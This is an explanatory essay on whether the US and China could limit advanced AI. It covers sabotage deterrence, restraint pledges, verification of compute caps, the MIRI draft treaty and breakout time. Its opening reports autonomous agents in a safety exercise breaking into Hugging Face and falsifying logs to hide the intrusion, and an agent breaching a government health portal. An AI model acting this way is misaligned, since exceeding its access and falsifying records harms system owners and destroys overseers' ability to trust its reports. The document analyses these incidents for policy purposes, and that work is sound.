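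The danger of losing control of AI is no longer purely theoretical. VOA cites a Reuters report that, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to hide the break-in. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data. Nobody intended either breach, and the second crossed a national border.

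Starfish Prime was a comparable demonstration of danger, but officials could see at once that another explosion in orbit would ruin more satellites. The OpenAI incidents did limited harm, and one can reasonably conclude from them either that the danger will grow as models become more capable or that companies need better security. The incidents make it easier to argue for caution but do not show that a more capable system would threaten a state.

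### What the two countries could still compete in

A limit on the next AI systems would leave the two countries competing in several other areas, most actively in chips. Bessent said the most advanced processor that Chinese buyers could get under licence was Nvidia's H200, which is not the company's best. They have ordered few, and he thinks China's own chip industry is probably many years behind. On 16 November the US Commerce Department also restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in data centres abroad, which they had been able to rent. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that Beijing threatened to retaliate.

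The two countries also compete to get other countries to use their technology. Xi Jinping has urged governments to adopt open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt, and has proposed a shared development community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) describes this as an alternative to costly Western systems. Either country could win many of these users with existing models. Both could also keep building specialized military systems, such as drones or software that analyzes satellite images.

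These would be good substitutes if the next systems turned out to be only better versions of the present ones, just as offensive missiles were a substitute for the missile defenses limited by the ABM Treaty. An agreement would be more urgent for a system that could disarm a nuclear power, but these would be poor substitutes for such a system, since no number of chip sales would make up for that.

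Some of these contests would also make the limit harder to maintain. A country that keeps buying chips and building data centres for permitted work gets closer to being able to train a forbidden model. American export controls slow China down, but Beijing also sees them as evidence that Washington intends to keep its lead, which makes an offer of mutual restraint harder to believe.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

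*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, proposes that rivals could hold each other back without a treaty. Under what the paper calls mutual assured AI malfunction, each would know that others would sabotage any attempt to dominate through AI, first by hacking and if necessary by bombing. Like the ABM Treaty, this relies on each side staying vulnerable, though the exposed targets would be data centres rather than cities.

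In terms of the payoff example, a credible threat of sabotage lowers the reward for racing alone, so it could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. It could also support an agreement by giving each side a way to respond to cheating. Katzke and Futerman think the prospect of war alone may be enough to enforce an agreement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who wants a worldwide halt, goes further, arguing that governments should be willing to destroy a forbidden data centre by airstrike.

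A country can wait until it is attacked before retaliating with nuclear weapons, and it hopes never to use them. Sabotage, however, works only before the rival has finished, when nobody can be sure what the rival is building or how close it is. A government that waits for better evidence may act too late, so it has a reason to act early. By the standard of Kent and colleagues, this arrangement is unstable because it rewards whoever moves first in a crisis.

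Writers disagree widely about whether any state would launch a preventive attack. Patell and Guest put Hendrycks and his colleagues among those who think preventive conflict most likely, and another group of researchers among those who think it least likely. China has given no public sign that it is considering such an attack. Before the November summit, Xi welcomed Trump at the airport with a hug, according to The Straits Times. Leaders do not usually greet a rival this way if they expect it to end their country's independence soon, so Chinese leaders either do not expect a decisive American advantage or do not expect it soon.

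### Promising not to use an advantage

Patell and Guest look for a way to prevent such a war even if the United States builds powerful AI first. They call it "restraint", which means convincing China and others that the United States would not use the technology to threaten their survival ("trampling"). It does not mean forgoing the technology.

The promise is hard to make believable. How the United States behaves while rivals can still hurt it is weak evidence of how it would behave once they could not. Governments also change, and a president may ignore a predecessor's promise. Breaking a public pledge would damage a government's reputation, but an aggressive government could make the pledge, wait until it had the advantage and then accept the damage. American voters might not even punish it for doing so.

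Even the public destruction of American germ weapons under Nixon may not have convinced the Soviet military. A promise about AI would require more trust, because the United States would keep the capability. Patell and Guest therefore consider measures that would make it difficult or impossible to trample other countries' sovereignty, such as writing respect for it into the rules that govern how a model behaves. They admit that the strongest of these measures depend on technology that does not exist yet.

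They are more hopeful because China might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one to trample China. Suppose China thought each of these had a 50% chance of being true. The chance of being trampled would then be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. An American promise that persuaded China to halve its estimate of the last one would lower the total to about 6%. If China would risk war only above 10%, a promise it half believed would be enough. But as the technology improved, China would grow surer of the first two, and the promise would have to lower its third estimate further to keep the total below 10%.

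This strategy could suit an American government that refuses to slow down. It would not reduce the risk of losing control of the system, and might make people more comfortable building one. Patell and Guest say that deliberately keeping the two countries' AI roughly equal, or not building superintelligence at all, would also reduce the risk of war, and they do not claim their strategy is the best option.

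### Who would decide

In the Cold War the US government owned or paid for almost everything it gave up. Nixon could end the biological programme with a memorandum because the laboratories at Fort Detrick belonged to the Army. The most capable American AI models belong to companies, which built them to sell. A president who wanted to stop the next generation of models would probably need a law, and the companies would have money and arguments to oppose it.

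Companies can choose on their own to restrict their models. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from public release so that hackers could not exploit it, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. That limited who could use the model but not Anthropic's ability to train a better one. A company that gives up more risks losing customers to its competitors, and it cannot commit its foreign rivals to do the same. Only governments could make an agreement between the two countries.

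Both governments have shown that they can overrule companies. The United States restricts which chips Nvidia may sell to China, and China blocked Meta from buying a Chinese-founded AI tool. They have used this power mainly to keep technology from each other. Limiting their own companies' models would take the same kind of authority but would have less domestic support.

Patell and Guest add that foreign governments' beliefs about the companies may matter as much as the law. When DeepMind built a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently linked the program's abilities to American state power. Chinese officials may therefore treat a private American project as a government one, and would probably not accept a company's independence as an excuse for a broken agreement.

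Some of the people who build these systems are now asking for a change of course. On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of an AI a thousand times more capable than they are, and urged researchers to leave the "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, shared his essay and called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Her party takes control of Congress in January but has shown little sign yet of adopting her position, and President Donald Trump could veto such a law.

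### Where Washington and Beijing stand

Trump has ruled out a slowdown. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails 'super intelligence' while calls for caution at APEC summit*. His administration uses SI, short for "super intelligence", to mean AI of every kind, so American statements about it may not refer to the systems that worry Katzke and Futerman. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said that its "bad elements" needed careful management.

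China speaks more favourably of international rules. Its foreign ministry wants the United Nations to play a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. That would suit a country that is behind, because it would give Beijing a say over American companies. China has not offered to stop its own AI development. Xi's support for open-source models also works against international rules, since a government cannot recall a model that people around the world have downloaded.

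Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI. Bessent said at the time that one purpose was to keep the models away from non-state actors. He and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng held a first session in September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. A few days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced the dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which differ mainly in that the American one uses "SI" and the Chinese one uses "AI".

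The White House gave no date for opening the channel and did not say which incidents would trigger a warning or what information the two sides would share, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an obvious trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. He added that each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents. A warning might stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, and that would be useful even if neither country slowed its AI development.

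*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The next session of the dialogue was due by the end of the month. It is unclear whether the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November replaced it.

After Shenzhen, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. The agreement, which he considered a major achievement, would extend a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Joe Biden that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons.

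The new understanding rests largely on Bessent's word and, according to VOA, appears in no written statement from the talks. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that AI should always remain under human control, but mentions no agreement about military decisions. Neither government has explained how it would monitor the other, and they still have to settle what counts as a major operation, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Liao supports the idea, but warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the AI's recommendations unless the limits are clear. An officer could approve every recommendation within seconds and still comply with the wording of the agreement.

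No agreement between the two governments so far requires either to forgo a system it could build. Like the anti-satellite pledge, the understanding on military decisions would restrict one dangerous practice without limiting the wider competition. Bessent insisted that it had "nothing to do with competition". McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at a summit of the G20 group of large economies in Miami, where they have to settle tariff cuts and an expiring trade truce.

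## Could each side see whether the other kept to a limit on AI?

Trump and Xi could agree that humans should take part in military decisions without settling how to check that they do. They could hardly do the same with a limit on how powerful an AI either country may train, because a government that stopped at the limit would want to know that its rival had stopped too. How well it could tell depends on visibility, and whether it could react in time depends on breakout time.

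Most proposals would limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, but an inspector with access to the chips can count the operations. Very large training runs also need specialised chips, buildings and electricity, some of which outsiders can see.

### What outsiders can see

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how small a data centre must be to avoid standing out. Researchers measure AI hardware in H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia chip that performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A site with 10,000 of these chips draws about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which turns into heat, so it needs tall cooling towers or large water chillers. These look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every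 data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below.

The table also shows how long each size of site would take to perform a given number of operations. These times assume that every chip runs at full speed, and real training would take perhaps twice as long.

| H100-equivalents | What an outsider would see | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
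| 10,000 | Large cooling equipment on a small building | About a day | About four months |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hotel or hospital | 12 days | About three years |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | About four months | More than 30 years |

The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review. Satellites can therefore spot a site that could finish such a run within a few months, but they are a poor check on a run a hundred times smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten's threshold rests on one public study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

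Electricity records help less, because data centres use power steadily day and night, as do aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. A foreign government would also need the local utility's cooperation to see the records.

Chips are easier to track at the factory than after they leave it. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest. That would leave about a million unaccounted for, and one per cent of those would be enough for a site with 10,000 chips.

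A government trying to hide chips could also disguise the building. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a country could run 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, but only under demanding conditions. Few factories make the pressure vessels, and trackers can follow the ships that lay power cables. Chips would be easier to hide in mines, and easier still in ordinary industrial buildings, where deliveries and staff would attract no attention.

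### What stays out of sight

The same chips can train a new model or run an old one for customers, and a satellite image cannot show which they are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a state could split a large training run among several innocent-looking data centres, or blur the difference between training and ordinary use. Limiting how fast chips can exchange data might help, because large training runs exchange much more data than ordinary use does. Existing technology could probably impose such a limit, but the method has many drawbacks.

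Checks on chips would not catch a country that stole its rival's best model, because a trained model is a file and the country would have no training run to hide. Algorithms are even harder to monitor, because a better way to train a model can start as an idea in one researcher's head. A cap on training also would not limit the compute that a finished model uses to work through a problem, and newer methods get better results by using more of it.

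### How the proposed checks would work

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), says inspectors have to confirm both that each country used its declared chips as it said and that it has no undeclared ones. A full system would combine several kinds of check.

- Each country registers its chips by type, location and serial number, and inspectors follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think the supply chain is concentrated enough to make this feasible today. Finding the chips that companies have already sold is harder.

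- Inspectors visit registered sites, count the chips and install cameras. They can also demand to see a suspicious site that the country has not declared. International inspectors already monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities, so the routine is familiar.

- Operators keep a record of each training run, including the code and data. Inspectors choose parts of it and run them again on computers that both governments trust. If the results match, that part of the record is probably true. Researchers still need tests that would catch code and data that someone had designed to fool the rerun.

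- Devices record what the chips do. The chip itself could keep a log, a tap on the cables could copy the traffic between chips, or a meter could show how much power they use. Many chips have basic security features, but a government may not trust a log from a chip that its rival's companies designed. Engineers would have to add the taps and meters and protect them from tampering.

- Intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and interviews with staff might reveal what the equipment missed. Governments could use these methods now, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that was determined to cheat.

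Baker and colleagues judged in 2025 that a state could probably evade the hardware checks until researchers made substantial progress. A year later, Koopmanschap and Barten still found unsolved problems in monitoring declared chips, but thought the system would fail first because of undeclared ones.

Inspectors would need very exact records to rule out a forbidden training run. At full speed, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. A forbidden run of 10²⁴ would be 4% of that, so inspectors would have to account for more than 96% of what the site could have done. At a site ten times larger, the figure would be more than 99.6%. Real workloads never use chips fully, so inspectors would also have to estimate how much computing a given workload should use, which Baker and colleagues list among the problems still to solve. A cheater could hide a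 small run within the error in that estimate.

### Between silos and germs

A large data centre is about as easy to find as a missile silo. But a silo has only one use, while a data centre, like a fermenter, can be used for permitted or forbidden work. Chips are easier to control than germs in one respect, because a laboratory can grow a stock of anthrax from a small sample, while a country that wants more advanced chips has to get them from one of a few factories.

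Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the strongest inspection systems for nuclear weapons had no known major failures, though states had rarely tried to cheat them. Weaker systems did fail, as when Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon because inspectors concentrated on the sites it had declared. Proposals for verifying limits on AI may have the same weakness, since Koopmanschap and Barten found that they deal more with watching known chips than with finding hidden ones.

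Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements any trained expert can repeat, such as counts of the neutrons that warheads give off, while no instrument can yet show that an AI model is harmless.

A compute cap avoids this problem by limiting the number of operations used in training, but that number is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. Inspectors could confirm that a country had kept to the cap and still not know whether its models were safe.

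Whistleblowers may also be a weaker safeguard than they seem. The Soviet germ weapons programme stayed hidden for years despite its enormous staff, and a secret AI project could employ far fewer people.

### The MIRI draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, has drafted two versions of a treaty. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) revises it to centre on the United States and China. The main limits are the same in both.

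- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or add more than 10²³ operations of training to a model that already exists.

- A country must report any run above 10²² in advance, with its code. Smaller runs need no permission. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²².

- Within 120 days, each country must put every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared site and register it. Sixteen of the chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private people would own that many. At full speed they would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

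- Governments must restrict research into better training methods, more efficient AI chips, and training that spreads across many small sites.

The cap is low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. By the middle of that year, 50 to 100 models had already passed the cap. The treaty would let people keep using these models but not retrain them heavily. Other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would set the cap at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷, and the higher of these would let companies train models larger than most of today's. MIRI chose a low number because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model.

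The book's draft lets a majority of a 15-member council make most decisions. In the later draft, the council starts with only the United States and China, and each has a veto, which is closer to what either might accept. But the council also approves inspections of suspicious sites, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own territory, much as the Soviet Union could have blocked Security Council action over its biological weapons. A refusal would at least be a warning, and Baker and colleagues suggest that governments could treat it as evidence of cheating.

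Both versions begin with sanctions against violators. The book's draft then allows "Protective Actions", which include hacking, seizing chips and destroying data centres by military force. Other members would promise not to retaliate. A country that had left the treaty could still be a target. This might work against a small state, but neither the United States nor China is likely to accept a missile strike on its territory as lawful. If either of them broke the treaty, the more believable penalty is that the other would start training again.

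Scher and colleagues accept that there is no political will for the treaty yet. They also think two countries would not be enough for long. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China stopped too, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

### How better algorithms weaken a fixed cap

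Developers keep finding ways to get the same results from less compute. If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of 3 each year, then after two years a permitted run would match a run done today with 9 times the compute. If it falls by a factor of 6 a year, the permitted run would match one with 36 times the compute.

The table repeats the calculation for two higher estimates and shows how a site that satellites can detect today could become too small for them to detect.

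| Yearly fall in compute needed | After two years, a permitted run matches one today that is larger by | Chips needed in two years for a run that takes 10,000 today | Time until a run of 10²⁴ matches one of 10²⁶ today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 times | About 1,100 | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 36 times | About 280 | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | 256 times | About 40 | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | 3,600 times | About 3 | 1.1 years |

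Researchers disagree widely about which row is right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that put the factor at roughly 2 to 6. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts it at several times a year and possibly ten or more. The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, with a weighted average of 60 and a median of 16. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead measured how much models improved each year at the same compute, and its estimates ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units on its scale of capability.

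MIRI's high figure measures how quickly later models match a level that an earlier one reached. Catching up is probably easier than going first, because developers can copy methods known to work. If so, permitted models might soon reach today's frontier and then improve more slowly.

A cap on compute might also slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that much of the measured progress may result from growing compute, which has risen about fourfold a year for notable models. If developers could no longer increase compute, the outcomes in the lower rows of the table would be less likely. But a single discovery can disrupt a steady trend. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at a factor of 3 a year.

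This is why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as compute. It calls such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea" but sees no alternative. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could check compliance because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills. Inspectors would interview researchers, watch where they worked, and check permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods. That is a lot of surveillance, and a few careful people might still evade it. Scher and colleagues reply that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more, but this will not persuade anyone who doubts that superintelligence is near.

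### How fast a cheater could get ahead

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the American lead over China at about seven months. If the United States stopped and China secretly continued at the same pace, the United States would have about that long to notice before it fell behind. China would have no such margin, because American cheating would immediately widen the existing lead, so China has more reason to insist on strict checks.

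A country without large data centres would have to build one. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the shortest schedule for a gigawatt site is 12 months. But the United States and China already have the buildings and the chips. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁶ operations in 12 days at full speed, so a government that expelled its inspectors might finish a forbidden training run within a month, whereas a nationwide missile defence would have taken years to build.

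Scher and colleagues recognise this danger. If governments scrapped the chips and the factories, a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Their treaty would keep the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and would therefore rely on detecting cheating and responding quickly.

The chips would help the victim as well as the cheater. Coe and Vaynman's model suggests that a short breakout time is tolerable if the other side notices at once and can respond just as fast. A rival that had kept its data centres could start its own run within days of an expulsion, though after several years of a research ban it might have more trouble finding people to design one. This assumes that the cheater would need several runs over many months to gain a decisive advantage. If one run were enough, a fast response would come too late, as it might with a nuclear weapon already in orbit.

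### When countries could leave, and when limits would relax

Finke proposes that any member could leave after four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke reasons that if an outsider that already had enough chips for a training run at the limit could build a data centre in four months, a longer notice period might hold members back while the outsider overtook them. Without a capable outsider, Finke would leave the withdrawal clause out.

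This notice period would give much less protection than the ABM Treaty's six months, because a country that already had data centres could prepare during the notice and start training the day it ended. Under MIRI's book draft, a departing country would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its chips. A government that believed its survival was at stake would probably refuse. Finke assumes that little except concern for reputation would hold the great powers to an agreement.

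Countries also need to know how the limit would end if it worked. None of the treaties Finke surveyed set specific criteria for that. Finke recommends a five-year agreement that creates an organisation to write the conditions for raising the cap. These conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society, and members would have to accept them. If members could not agree in time, they could extend the limit for two years or let it lapse.

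An end date is easy to check but doesn't depend on whether AI has become safer, and companies could spend the last months preparing to race. Better measures of safety are harder to agree on. One possible condition for ending the limit is that paid testers fail to make a system produce harmful output. In one trial Finke describes, testers worked for 3,000 hours and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

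A fixed cap would also become less effective as training methods improve. If efficiency rises by a factor of 3 a year, a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations would after five years achieve as much as one of about 2.4 × 10²⁶ today, which is near or above the largest runs so far. Finke accepts that a compute limit would not by itself stop AI from improving. The organisation would therefore need the power to lower the cap during the five years, as well as to write the conditions for raising it.

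### The secrecy and speed objections

Inspectors at a data centre would come close to models that cost companies a great deal to build and that a spy could copy. The United States rejected the biological weapons protocol in 2001 partly to protect company secrets, and American AI companies have more to lose. MIRI's later version would let inspectors read code and data on site but not remove storage devices. Baker and colleagues want both sides to vet the monitoring equipment, and would not monitor small-scale computing.

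Baker (2023) replies that the superpowers accepted similar risks when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. They also expanded inspections gradually, starting with intermediate-range missiles before moving to long-range ones. This precedent applies well to locating data centres, since satellites can already find the largest ones, but less well to checking what happens inside them, because an AI inspector has to learn something about the software. Whether governments could learn enough without exposing the rest of the software depends on equipment that engineers have not yet finished.

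Gathering chips into fewer places raises a different security problem, which is another example of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. Scher and colleagues favour concentrating chips partly because they would be easier to disable if a country cheats, but a government that feared sabotage would see that as a reason to refuse.

Fujimoto and Benz argue that nuclear weapons developed over decades, while AI may change substantially during a single negotiation. They suggest that it may be too early for arms control on AI, and that governments could begin by telling each other more about their military research. Wasil and colleagues answer that treaties can adapt, and cite how New START dealt with hypersonic weapons. MIRI's drafts would let the head of the technical body change a cap immediately for thirty days. After that, in the version built around the United States and China, either country could veto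 the change, so it would last only if both accepted it.

*The Closing Window* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same speed and argues against waiting. If better algorithms let someone train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip, limits on compute would probably become unworkable. Delay also gives companies time to sell more chips that no foreign government has counted. Registering chips would not require either country to stop training anything, but it gets harder each year they wait.
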